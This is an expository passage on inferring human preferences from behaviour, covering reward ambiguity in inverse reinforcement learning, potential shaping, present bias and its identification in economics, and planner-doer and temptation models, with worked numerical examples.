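The steps depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the reasonable pair, so that choosing the simplest pair would select it. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring $c$ to be small, but they give no numerical limit. One referee made a similar complaint about a constant in the submitted draft, in reviews that the NIPS machine learning conference published in 2018. The size of $c$ matters because, in the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program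 length halves the probability. If $c$ is 20 bits, two pairs of "comparable" complexity can differ in probability by a factor of about a million.

A strict simplicity prior might favor a reasonable reward over its negative, but this would reflect the language used to measure simplicity rather than the person's preferences. In a language with a built-in command for minimizing and none for maximizing, the prior could favor the negative instead.

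The fourth step is also weaker than the others, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it only as a conjecture. Every degenerate pair contains the human policy, and the shortest program for that policy might work by applying a sensible planner to a sensible reward. The sensible pair would then be as simple as any other. Showing that human preferences are complicated does not rule this out, because human behavior is complicated too.

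Their best reply is that a reasonable pair has to contain more information than the behavior does. In one experiment, people changed what they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers. A reasonable pair must classify this effect as a bias, specify its size for chocolate and for wine, and not classify paying more for better chocolate as a bias. People disagree on such judgments. Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and participants who heard arguments about the Allais paradox sometimes changed their minds about which choice was rational. This makes it unlikely that the policy alone determines a single decomposition, though it does not rule it out. After reading the authors' explanation, the same referee found the assumption convincing and raised the paper's score.

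Another reply rules out some accounts but leaves others. It is that the analyst should look for a single planner that fits everyone, because people have similar brains and each person uses the same brain for many tasks. Suppose a second person walks past the shop every evening. The indifferent planner cannot fit both people, because it makes everybody behave alike. The greedy planner still fits both, with a reward for whatever each person does. The anti-greedy planner also fits both.

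Assuming that both people share one planner also rules out one of the two sensible accounts, for a questionable reason. The tempted planner always buys when the display is visible, so it cannot describe the second person. The forgetful planner can describe both people if the first likes crisps and the second does not. An analyst who assumes a shared planner will therefore conclude that the first person wants crisps. That conclusion may be wrong if the second person is merely better at resisting displays, and the two purchase records cannot show whether it is wrong. The same limit applies to methods that learn a planner from data.

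### Normative assumptions

People routinely judge what others want and when they are mistaken, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity, and that they did not learn these from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*. A normative assumption specifies which part of behavior expresses preference and which part is error, and observed behavior cannot confirm or refute it. The standard methods already depend on such assumptions, including full rationality and Boltzmann rationality. Trusting what people report about themselves is also a normative assumption, because a policy describes speech along with other behavior.

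Evidence from inside the decision process can help if the analyst has a way to interpret it. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his were stronger. She calls. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter him and expect to lose because he seems confident. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, a reader of the code could see whether it calculated the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner, provided the variables meant what their names suggest.

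*Normative assumptions need not be complex*, a later essay, illustrates its title with a short program that searches an agent's code for a part that scores histories and a part that uses those scores to choose actions. If the program finds both, it returns the scoring part as the agent's reward. The program can be far shorter than the reward it finds. Applied to a human brain, it would find no parts so neatly labeled and would return a reward of zero. A version for people would therefore have to include assumptions about how people work.

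### When the planner is known

Even an analyst who knows the planner exactly cannot fully recover the reward. Suppose a person at a corner can enter a shop or go straight home. In the shop, the person can buy crisps or leave empty-handed, and either way then goes home, where the example ends. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.5, so delaying a reward by one step halves its value.

| State | Action | Next state | Original reward | Shaped reward |
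|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | Enter the shop | Shop | 0 | 5 |
| Corner | Go home | Home | 2 | 2 |
| Shop | Buy crisps | Home | 6 | −4 |
| Shop | Leave empty-handed | Home | 0 | −10 |

Under the original reward, entering the shop is worth $0 + 0.5 \times 6 = 3$, compared with 2 for going home. Under the shaped reward, entering is also worth 3, since $5 + 0.5 \times (-4) = 3$. Inside the shop, buying is worth 6 points more than leaving in both cases. Because the differences between actions are equal, a Boltzmann-rational person behaves identically under both rewards and makes mistakes equally often. But the original reward describes someone who likes crisps, while the shaped reward describes someone who likes walking into shops and dislikes everything that happens there.

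The change from one reward to the other is an instance of *potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999 in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Give each state $s$ any number $\Phi(s)$, with zero for states where everything ends, and define

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The table uses $\Phi = 10$ for the shop and 0 elsewhere. The person receives a bonus on entering the shop and pays it back on leaving, and discounting makes the two cancel exactly. In general, every action's value in state $s$ falls by $\Phi(s)$, so the ranking of the actions stays the same. The cancellation relies on exponential discounting, where each step of delay reduces value by the same factor, and hyperbolic discounting requires a separate analysis.

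*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) gives a short proof of this for the noisy-choice model used in both economics and machine learning. It also states the converse, which goes back to the economists Magnac and Thesmar. If two reward functions depend only on the state and the action and produce the same choice probabilities, they differ by potential shaping.

When rewards can also depend on the next state, behavior leaves them more ambiguous. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that moving reward between the possible results of an action doesn't change behavior as long as the average reward stays the same. For example, if a lottery ticket wins one time in ten, a person who gets 10 points from winning and none from losing will buy as often as a person who gets 1 point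 either way. An observer could tell them apart only if the odds changed.

Skalse and colleagues consider such ambiguity harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same answer to the analyst's question. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) applies this test to the standard behavioral models. If the person is Boltzmann-rational, all the rewards that fit also rank all policies in the same order, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. Perfectly optimal behavior reveals less. If someone always picks the best of three dishes, we can't tell which of the other two is better, while occasional errors would show it.

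The guarantee no longer holds when conditions change. Suppose the shop closes and the road past it leads straight home. With the scores in the table, the person who loves crisps goes home directly, since 2 is more than 0, but the person who likes entering shops still heads for the shop, since 5 is more than 2. If the shop instead stays open and $\gamma$ rises to 0.9, entering is worth 5.4 under the original reward, so the person enters, but 1.4 under the shaped reward, so the person goes home.

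Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny change in $\gamma$ can be enough to change the behavior, because $\Phi$ can be as large as one likes. With $\Phi = 1{,}000$ for the shop, entering scores 500 and buying scores −994. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the behavior is unchanged. At $\gamma = 0.51$, entering the shop is worth −6.94 and the person goes home. An analyst who dismissed such huge rewards as absurd would probably be right, but would be making another assumption that cannot be inferred from the choices.

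Economists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming a value for the reward of one action in each state. Kang calls this a normalization rather than a restriction because it does not limit which choices the model can fit. But predictions about the closed shop depend on the value chosen. An analyst who sets the reward for leaving empty-handed to 0 has, before looking at any data, ruled out the possibility that the person dislikes being in shops. Observing behavior in several environments is safer when possible. Rawat and Rust report a proof that sufficiently varied environments guarantee correct predictions in new ones, even if the reward remains partly unknown.

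Unknown beliefs can cause the same problem. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI system that has correctly learned the effects of two treatments and always chooses the one it expects to work better. They then consider patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. Two internal models of the disease can make the same predictions for all past cases and still lead the system to choose opposite treatments for these patients.

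### Working with a set of rewards

An analyst can also accept the ambiguity and report every reward that fits, which researchers call the *feasible reward set*. For an optimal agent, the set follows from simple inequalities. If the person at the corner enters the shop and buys crisps, and $\gamma$ is 0.5, the rewards must satisfy

$$r_{\text{enter}} + 0.5\, r_{\text{buy}} \ge r_{\text{home}} \quad\text{and}\quad r_{\text{buy}} \ge r_{\text{leave}}$$

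Both columns of the table satisfy the inequalities, and so does a reward of zero for everything. Each new environment adds inequalities and may shrink the set of rewards that satisfy them all.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, extend the method to people who all make mistakes. For each demonstrator $k$, the analyst declares a limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far that person's behavior falls short of the best possible. The feasible set then contains the rewards that respect every limit:

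$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_k) \le \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every } k$$

$J_r(\pi)$ is the average discounted reward that policy $\pi$ earns under reward $r$, and $\pi_k$ is the demonstrator's policy. Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set of candidate rewards but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove that the remaining rewards can make the truly best behavior nearly optimal even if no demonstrator behaves nearly that well, provided that the demonstrators' combined strengths are broad enough.

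They tested this on a simulated grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. They measured how far the truly best behavior fell short of optimal under the inferred reward. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. With a standard method that assumes noisy rationality, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method treated the detours most demonstrators took as something they wanted.

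The method depends on the declared limits being right, because limits that are too strict exclude the true reward. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning the limits when they are unknown, but for a daily smoker, that amounts to deciding the answer. Let $u$ be the value of smoking today compared with not smoking, on a scale from −1 to 1. If $u$ is negative, the smoker loses $|u|$ every day. A limit of 0.1 excludes any smoker for whom not smoking is better by more than 0.1. To allow for someone who would gain 0.5 a day by quitting, the analyst must declare a limit of at least 0.5, and the feasible set then runs from −0.5 to 1. Data from a thousand other daily smokers would not shrink it, because people with the same craving make the same mistake. The demonstrators on the grid could make up for one another's ignorance because each knew a different portal.

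## Modeling choices that change as rewards come near

Specifying how large people's mistakes are reveals little about their preferences when everyone makes the same mistake. Describing the mistake itself can help more. In the most studied kind, people give a reward more weight as it comes near. For example, someone decides at breakfast to skip dessert, then orders it when the trolley arrives. Unlike a daily smoker, this person chooses both for and against the temptation, so the record of their choices at least contains signs of a conflict.

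### Three ways to discount the future

A *discount function* $d(t)$ gives the weight a person puts on a reward $t$ steps away, compared with the same reward now. Three forms are common.

| Form | Weight $d(t)$ | Example | Weight now and after 1, 2 and 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | $\gamma^t$ | $\gamma = 0.5$ | 1, 0.50, 0.25, 0.13 |
| Hyperbolic | $1/(1+kt)$ | $k = 1$ | 1, 0.50, 0.33, 0.25 |
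| Quasi-hyperbolic | 1 now, $\beta\delta^t$ later | $\beta = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.9$ | 1, 0.45, 0.41, 0.36 |

With exponential discounting, each further step of delay cuts the weight by the same factor. With hyperbolic discounting, the first step in the example halves the weight, but the third removes only a quarter of what is left. The quasi-hyperbolic form puts the special pull of the present into one number. The long-run factor $\delta$ applies at every step, while the present-bias factor $\beta$ applies once, to everything that is not immediate. If $\beta = 1$, the person discounts exponentially. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the $\beta$ in the Boltzmann formula.)

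Evans and colleagues illustrate the effect with money. To a hyperbolic discounter with $k = 1$, \$100 today is worth 100 and \$110 tomorrow is worth 55, so she takes the \$100. If both payments are 30 days further away, they are worth about 3.23 and 3.44, so she plans to wait for the \$110. On the thirtieth day she changes her mind and takes the \$100. An exponential discounter never does this, because the 30-day delay reduces both values by the same factor. Strotz showed in 1955 that no other form of discounting is consistent in this way. Some economists explain such reversals by modeling the person as two selves, a planner and an impulsive one, instead of using a non-exponential discount function.

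### Three ways to plan

Someone whose preferences will change must plan for the change, ignore it or resist it. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates these three responses with a gym example. A person at the front desk can buy a membership, for a reward of −1, or go home, for a reward of 0. A member at the gym door can exercise, for a reward of −16, or go home, for a reward of 0. Anyone who exercises then enjoys the benefits, for a reward of 30. The discount function is $1/(1+t)$.

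At the desk, the plan to buy, exercise and enjoy the benefits is worth

$$-1 + \frac{-16}{2} + \frac{30}{3} = 1,$$

which is better than going home. At the gym door, the rest of the same plan is worth

$$-16 + \frac{30}{2} = -1,$$

which is worse than going home. The person has learned nothing new in between. The effort is now immediate and counts in full, while the benefit has grown only from 10 to 15.

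A *resolute* agent sticks to the plan that looked best at the start. A *naive* agent makes the plan that looks best now and doesn't foresee that she will abandon it. A *sophisticated* agent correctly predicts her later choices and makes the best plan she can given them.

| Agent | At the desk | At the door | Value of the outcome, seen from the desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Buys | Exercises | 1 |
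| Naive | Buys | Goes home | −1 |
| Sophisticated | Goes home | Never gets there | 0 |

All three have the same reward function and the same discount function. An analyst who assumes exponential discounting will misread at least one of them. With these rewards, an exponential discounter buys and exercises if $\gamma$ is above about 0.59 and otherwise stays away, so she never buys a membership and then goes home. If going home is worth 0 from both places, the analyst can explain the naive person without random errors only by concluding that buying a membership costs her nothing or is a pleasure in itself. To the same analyst, the sophisticated person looks like someone with no interest in fitness.

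The calculation doesn't show which valuation is mistaken. Without any discount for delay, exercising is worth 13 points in total, and by that standard the person at the door is making an error. But using that standard means choosing to recover the long-run self's utility, and the person at the door might dispute that choice.

### Inferring utilities, beliefs and discounting together

Evans and colleagues built these agents into a Bayesian model. The person follows the Boltzmann formula, with $\alpha$ in place of $\beta$ and each action's expected utility $EU$ in place of $Q$:

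$$EU_{s,n}[a] = \frac{U(s,a)}{1+kn} + \mathbb{E}\big[EU_{s',n+1}[a']\big]$$

$U(s,a)$ is the utility of action $a$ in state $s$, and $n$ is how many steps ahead the person is looking. When she actually acts, $n$ is 0. The second term is what she expects from the next state $s'$ and her own next action $a'$.

Naive and sophisticated agents differ only in how they predict $a'$. The naive agent assumes that her later self will weigh costs and benefits as she does now, with a delay of $n+1$. For the choice at the gym desk, she values exercising and its benefits at $-8 + 10 = 2$, so she expects to exercise. The sophisticated agent resets the delay to 0 and gets $-1$, so she expects to go home.

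The person may also be wrong about the world, so the model gives her a probability distribution over possible states and updates it as she observes things. The analyst then has to infer her utilities, initial beliefs, discount rate $k$, reliability $\alpha$, and type (naive, sophisticated or non-discounting). Evans and colleagues gave each a uniform prior over a limited range and computed the probability of every combination given the path she walked.

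In the main example, a person walks through a small town to find lunch. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way, and goes in. If she had wanted a donut from the start, she could have gone to an identical shop closer to where she started. If she simply preferred the café, she would have kept walking. Under the model, either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the donuts, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist them when she passed the shop. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop. She may be sophisticated and avoiding temptation, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop that she didn't know was closed.

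In one example, a person eats lunch twice at the donut shop and once at the café, taking Beth's detour to get to the café. The model still gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café. This probability rises if the analyst assumes beforehand that noisy choices are less likely. A model in which preferences don't change infers that the person prefers donuts and has to treat the detour as noise.

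Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with those of human judges. In the first experiment, 120 subjects saw Alice's or Beth's route and rated four explanations. They gave the highest ratings to the explanations that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. But they had been told that the walker knew the town, and had seen two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café. In a second experiment, 71 subjects wrote their own explanations without this background. They mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation, and the model ranked the explanations similarly.

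A third experiment tested the 0.59 figure by showing 50 subjects the three lunches. Of these, 27 (54 percent) thought that the walker preferred the café. Coin tosses would often produce such a split, so this is weak evidence that people make the same inference as the model. Even stronger agreement would not show that the inference is correct, because a model could match human judges by sharing their false assumptions about temptation. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgment.

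### What remains ambiguous when the discount function is known

The model reaches an answer partly because it limits what people can want. It infers utilities only for restaurants, which rules out the possibility that someone enjoys walking past a donut shop. Skalse and Abate ask what an analyst can infer without such limits. They assume that the analyst has complete data and knows the discount function, the level of noise, whether the person is naive or sophisticated, and the environment, which always ends within a fixed number of steps.

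Their first two results characterize exactly which rewards fit the behavior. For a Boltzmann-rational version of the naive agent, two reward functions produce the same behavior if and only if, in each state, the values a naive agent computes from them differ by the same amount for every action. The same holds for the sophisticated agent, using the values she computes. These conditions adapt potential shaping to people who change their minds. The resolute agent has no such characterization yet, because what she does in a state can depend on when she reaches it.

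The gym shows how much freedom this leaves. Going home is worth 0 in every row.

| What the person wants | Buy | Exercise | Enjoy the benefits | Best course if delay doesn't count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To be fit | −1 | −16 | 30 | Buy and exercise |
| To sign up for things | 1 | −1 | 0 | Buy and go home |
| Nothing the gym offers | −1 | −1 | 0 | Stay away |

Relative to going home, a naive person who wants to be fit values buying at 1 and exercising at −1. A naive person who likes to sign up for things assigns the same values, so the two behave identically and make random slips equally often. A sophisticated person who wants to be fit also behaves exactly like a sophisticated person who wants nothing the gym offers, because both value buying at −1 and exercising at −1. Making all four people exercise would help only the two who want to be fit.

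Two further theorems, which cover all three types of agent, show that the gym is not a special case. If two discount functions differ at any delay that can occur, there is some environment where the analyst cannot translate from one to the other. In that environment, whatever the person's true reward, another reward fits her behavior equally well but would lead to different behavior under the second discount function. The last theorem extends this result to almost every environment. It requires only that the person's actions affect the chance of reaching at least one state before the end, and that the two discount functions reduce a reward's value by different factors over the first step. The gym meets both conditions when the analyst compares hyperbolic discounting, which halves the reward's value over that step, with no discounting.

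These theorems matter because an analyst makes this same translation when he removes a present bias. He infers the reward from a person who discounts hyperbolically, then works out what she would do if she discounted exponentially or not at all. An ambiguity that is harmless when he only predicts her behavior can matter when he tries to correct it. The theorems prove only that a misleading alternative exists, and it might be so odd that any sensible prior would dismiss it. In the gym example, though, the alternative is that someone likes signing up and dislikes exercise, which is plausible.

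### When only the timing is known

An analyst usually has to infer the discount function too. In *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack (2021) prove that a rush before a deadline is not a sign of present bias. Some economists have taken it as one, since a present-biased person puts off unpleasant tasks.

In their model, a person must complete a task by a deadline or incur a penalty. Each day she learns her payoff from doing the task that day, which can be positive or negative, and decides whether to do it or wait. Payoffs are drawn independently each day from the same distribution. For each day, the analyst knows the exact probability that she completes the task if she hasn't already, but doesn't know the payoff distribution. She discounts quasi-hyperbolically, with present bias $\beta$, and believes that her present bias will be $\hat\beta$ in the future.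 She is sophisticated if $\hat\beta = \beta$ and fully naive if $\hat\beta = 1$.

Heidhues and Strack show that the chance of completion never falls as the deadline approaches, whatever the values of $\beta$, $\delta$ and $\hat\beta$. Even someone with no present bias waits for an easier day, and has less reason to wait as fewer days remain. Heidhues and Strack also prove the converse for people who are sophisticated or fully naive. For any pattern of completion probabilities that never falls, any $\beta$ and any $\delta$ below 1, some distribution of payoffs produces that pattern. For a sophisticated person, this also holds at $\delta = 1$. Completion probabilities alone therefore can't be used to narrow down $\beta$ or $\delta$.

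Suppose a person must fill in a form today or tomorrow. The form takes one hour on an easy day and three on a hard day, and the two are equally likely, so she expects it to take two hours tomorrow. With $\beta = \delta = 1$, she fills it in today only if today is easy, which happens half the time. With $\beta = 0.4$, tomorrow's two hours feel like 0.8, so she always waits. But if the form takes half an hour on an easy day and three and a half hours on a hard day, the average is still two hours, and a person with $\beta = 0.4$ also fills it in today half the time. An analyst who sees when the form was completed, but not how long it takes on easy and hard days, therefore can't tell whether $\beta$ is 1 or 0.4.

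Assuming a particular shape for the distribution doesn't solve the problem, because the estimate then depends on the shape assumed. Heidhues and Strack simulated a person with no present bias ($\beta = 1$), who had five days and payoffs drawn from a uniform distribution. They imagined an analyst who knows the mean and variance of the payoffs, knows that $\delta = 1$, and has unlimited data, but assumes the wrong shape. A normal distribution gives an estimate of $\beta$ of about 0.82, a logistic distribution 0.76, and an extreme value distribution 0.56 or 0.57. With 30 or 60 days of data, the estimates remained well below 1. The logistic result is the most worrying, because the Boltzmann formula for two actions makes the same assumption about hidden reasons. Most of the wrong models also fitted so well that an analyst with a limited sample would have had little reason to doubt them.

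If the analyst also learned each day how much the person would pay to keep the option of doing the task later, twenty days would be enough to pin down $\beta$ in this example, provided that $\delta$ was known. With five days, any $\beta$ between 0.82 and 1.28 would fit the data. Heidhues and Strack stress that their impossibility result covers only the timing of tasks of this kind, and that present bias may still be a major reason people finish at the last minute.

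### Exclusion restrictions

Some economists identify present bias from choices by adding assumptions. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) show in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that, for a sophisticated person, once the analyst sets the utility of one reference action to 0, every pair of $\beta$ and $\delta$ fits every possible pattern of choices, each with its own utility function. To choose among the pairs, the analyst needs an *exclusion restriction*, an assumption that something affects a person's future without affecting what an action is worth to her now.

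Their example is a shopper comparing one brand of margarine with another spread, such as butter. The price of a rival margarine shouldn't change what either is worth to her today. But buying a brand makes her loyal to it, which affects what she will pay later, and today's prices help predict future ones. If the rival's price affects her choice between this brand and butter, it must be because she is considering the future.

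In the simplest case, with only one period still to come, the restriction gives an equation:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{brand}\mid x_1)}{P(\text{butter}\mid x_1)} - \ln\frac{P(\text{brand}\mid x_2)}{P(\text{butter}\mid x_2)} = \beta\delta\,\Delta$$

The states $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ only in the rival's price. $\Delta$ is the difference between the two states in how much more buying the brand adds to expected future value than buying butter does. The analyst can compute it from the data. If the left side is 1 and $\Delta$ is 2, then $\beta\delta = 0.5$. That could mean strong present bias and no other discounting ($\beta = 0.5$, $\delta = 1$), or no present bias ($\beta = 1$, $\delta = 0.5$). To separate $\beta$ from $\delta$, the analyst needs a second restriction and at least three periods, because a person in the first period also weighs the second against the third, and $\beta$ does not affect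 how she compares those two.

Even with two valid restrictions, several pairs of $\beta$ and $\delta$ can fit, though the number is finite outside exceptional cases. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, had found the same for exponential discounting, where one restriction leaves a finite number of discount factors but may leave more than one. Imprecision is a bigger practical problem. In simulations by Abbring and colleagues, the data determined the product $\beta\delta$ well but each factor poorly, because the two enter the equations in nearly interchangeable ways. An earlier study of the same margarine purchases, which assumed exponential discounting, had estimated a weekly factor of 0.41. Taken literally, this makes a benefit four weeks away worth less than 3 percent of its immediate value. Present bias might explain such a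 low figure, but the data are proprietary and the published paper omits the estimates that would show it.

Other studies rely on different restrictions:

- Fang and Wang (2015), in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, study women's decisions to have mammograms and allow for naivety. They need circumstances that change a woman's prospects but not the immediate cost or benefit of the scan. Abbring and Daljord later showed that the proof of identification was incorrect, although Abbring and colleagues think that the model may be identified all the same.
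- Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi (2020), in *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models*, study insecticide-treated bed nets in rural Orissa, India, using a three-period model with its own exclusion restrictions. They estimate that a little over two-thirds of their sample is time-inconsistent. Their method fixes the preferences of consistent and sophisticated people uniquely, but only narrows those of naive people to a set.
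- Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, uses the way a sophisticated person's choices shift over time as a final date approaches. Time itself must then have no effect on what each action is worth.

Heidhues and Strack also hold payoffs steady over time, but they find that nothing can be learned. Their result differs from that of this last approach largely because of what each assumes about the person's hidden reasons for choosing. Abbring and colleagues take the distribution of those reasons as known, though they note that their kind of data cannot test the choice of distribution, whereas Heidhues and Strack leave the distribution unspecified.

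An exclusion restriction can also be false. A shopper who sees a rival brand on sale may feel cheated by the usual price of her own, and buy butter out of annoyance. An analyst using the model would mistake her annoyance for concern for the future. Interpreting even a simple preference reversal requires a similar assumption. Someone who takes one apple today over two tomorrow, but would wait the extra day a year from now, may be present-biased or may just be hungry today. Abbring and colleagues conclude that exclusion restrictions capture such reversals poorly, and suggest looking instead at whether people will pay to restrict their own later choices.

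### Foresight that varies with the situation

Near rewards can also dominate a person's choices because the person doesn't look further ahead. A fixed limit on foresight is a discount function that gives rewards a weight of 1 up to some number of steps and 0 beyond, and the theorems of Skalse and Abate cover it. But people look further ahead in some situations than in others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) models this variation in two simulated tasks. In one, 52 people crossed a road, and in the other, 47 people overtook cars on a highway.

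Their method first learns one reward function together with several policies. Each policy adds up the reward over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate of the reward after that. On the highway, these horizons range from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. A second component then learns how much weight to give each policy in each situation. On episodes held back from training, the method correctly predicted the participants' next action 64.7 percent of the time in the crossing task and 71.8 percent on the highway. A standard method that assumes unlimited foresight reached 54.9 and 62.9 percent.

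Although one method predicted better, the two inferred fairly similar rewards. The rewards had an average correlation of about 0.75 in the crossing task and 0.86 on the highway, not far below the correlation between repeated runs of the same method. A program that copied the participants without inferring rewards predicted better than either method, at 68.9 and 79.4 percent.

Evidence is mixed on whether the inferred foresight measures something real. Participants whose foresight varied less between situations reported more anxiety, but the relation was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for how well they did the task. On the highway, more impulsive people lengthened their foresight more when a car was close, but the measure of this lengthening agreed only weakly between training runs.

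The method also assumes that all the policies share a single reward. Without that restriction, a planner with unlimited foresight and a suitably different reward could make the same choices, so accuracy alone cannot show that the participants were looking only a few seconds ahead. Kim and colleagues propose testing this more directly by putting the same people under time pressure and seeing whether the inferred foresight shortens.

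## Modeling a planner and an impulsive self

In a model of discounting, someone who decides at breakfast to skip dessert but orders it at dinner has changed her preferences in between. In two-self models, the conflict occurs within a single moment, and her behavior depends on both a part of her that looks ahead and a part that responds to whatever is in front of it. An analyst who could separate the two parts could discard the impulse and keep the preference, but what remains differs between models.

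### Planner and doer

The economist Richard Thaler traces his version of this model to a dinner party he describes in his Nobel lecture, which Chicago Booth published. His fellow economics students quickly ate half a bowl of cashews. He put the rest in the pantry, and everyone thanked him. They then wondered why they were grateful, since in standard theory an extra option can't hurt someone who is free to turn it down.

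In 1981, Thaler and Hersh Shefrin answered by modeling a person as a small organization. The *doer* cares only about current pleasure, while the *planner* tries to maximize the sum of the doer's pleasures over time. The planner can make a commitment, such as moving the nuts, or use willpower, which in this model works through guilt. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) contrasts this with Strotz's earlier account, in which the conflicting selves exist at different times.

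The planner's ranking, which is based only on total pleasure, counts as the person's preference. Thaler says that with more foresight, he would have put out the right number of nuts and let his guests finish them. Guilt is a worse solution because it makes each nut less enjoyable. It could also mislead an analyst who asks guests to rate their enjoyment. A guest who stops out of guilt may report less pleasure than one who stops because the bowl is empty, even if both like cashews equally.

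### Self-control at a price

Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, give self-control an explicit cost. Their long-run self deals with a new short-run self in each period. Both get the same enjoyment from the present, but the short-run self ignores the future. The long-run self can change what the short-run self wants, at a cost to both, and the short-run self then acts. Fudenberg and Levine prove that the result is the same as if one person chose the action with the highest long-run value after subtracting the cost of control. In the simplest version, that cost is

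$$C(a) = \kappa\,\Big[\max_{a'} u(a') - u(a)\Big]$$

where $u(a)$ is the immediate pleasure of action $a$ and $\kappa$ sets how hard self-control is. The more pleasure the person gives up, the more it costs her to resist.

Suppose someone lives off her wealth and must decide how much of it to keep for later. If her utility is logarithmic and she discounts each period by $\delta$, the model implies that she saves the share

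$$s = \frac{\delta}{1+\kappa(1-\delta)}$$

With $\delta = 0.9$, she saves 90 percent of her wealth each period if self-control takes no effort, and 75 percent if $\kappa = 2$. An analyst who assumes that self-control takes no effort will infer $\delta = 0.75$ from the lower rate, and mistake the difficulty of saving for less concern for the future. Observing her for more periods won't correct this, because many pairs of $\delta$ and $\kappa$ give the same saving rate.

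A different setting could help separate $\delta$ from $\kappa$. Fudenberg and Levine imagine a person who visits a bank before going to a nightclub. There is nothing to consume at the bank, so the short-run self has no reason to object, and she can withdraw only what she plans to spend. She then saves the full 90 percent. Comparing her choices in the two settings would reveal both parameters, provided that the bank is free of temptation and she foresees the evening correctly.

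An experiment by Shiv and Fedorikhin, which Fudenberg and Levine discuss, suggests that self-control also depends on what else a person is thinking about. People memorized a number and then chose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. With real desserts, 63 percent of those remembering seven digits chose cake, compared with 41 percent of those remembering two. With photographs, the shares were 45 and 42 percent. Remembering five more digits is no reason to want cake, so a change in goals is unlikely to explain the gap with real desserts. However, the experimenters assumed that the cake was the temptation, and the percentages can't confirm that assumption.

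The analyst must also decide how long the present lasts. Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Timing and Self‐Control*, report that the standard model is too sensitive to this choice. If the short-run self cares only about the current period, adding periods in which nobody decides anything can change the predictions. The problem disappears if the short-run self looks slightly ahead.

### Temptation in the choice of menus

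Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, manage without a second self. In their example, a person chooses a restaurant in the morning and a meal at lunchtime. The restaurant matters to her because it determines the menu, and the value of a menu $A$ is

$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A}\big[u(x)+v(x)\big] - \max_{y \in A} v(y)$$

Here $u(x)$ is the value of a meal when it is the only one on offer, and $v(x)$ is how tempting it is. At lunchtime she picks the meal with the highest $u+v$. The second term subtracts the highest $v$ on the menu, whether or not she eats that meal. The self-control needed to choose $x$ therefore lowers her utility by $\max_y v(y) - v(x)$. Gul and Pesendorfer call $u$ the *commitment ranking*, and it represents the person's preference.

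Let the vegetarian dish have $u=5$ and $v=0$, and the hamburger $u=2$ and $v=2$. The sums are 5 and 4, so she eats the vegetarian dish. A menu with both is worth $5-2=3$. The vegetarian dish alone is worth 5, and the hamburger alone is worth $4-2=2$. She would therefore rather go to a vegetarian restaurant than to one that serves both, although she would eat the same dish at either.

The table compares her with three other people. In the columns for $u$ and $v$, the first number is for the vegetarian dish and the second for the hamburger.

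| Person | $u$ | $v$ | Eats, if both are on offer | Vegetarian only | Both | Hamburger only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feels no temptation | 5, 2 | 0, 0 | Vegetarian dish | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Resists | 5, 2 | 0, 2 | Vegetarian dish | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Gives in | 5, 2 | 0, 4 | Hamburger | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Prefers hamburgers | 2, 5 | 0, 0 | Hamburger | 2 | 5 | 5 |

An analyst who sees only what people eat for lunch can't distinguish the first person from the second, or the third from the fourth. Their choices of restaurant do distinguish them, because the second and third would give something up to have the hamburger taken off the menu, while the first doesn't care and the fourth would object.

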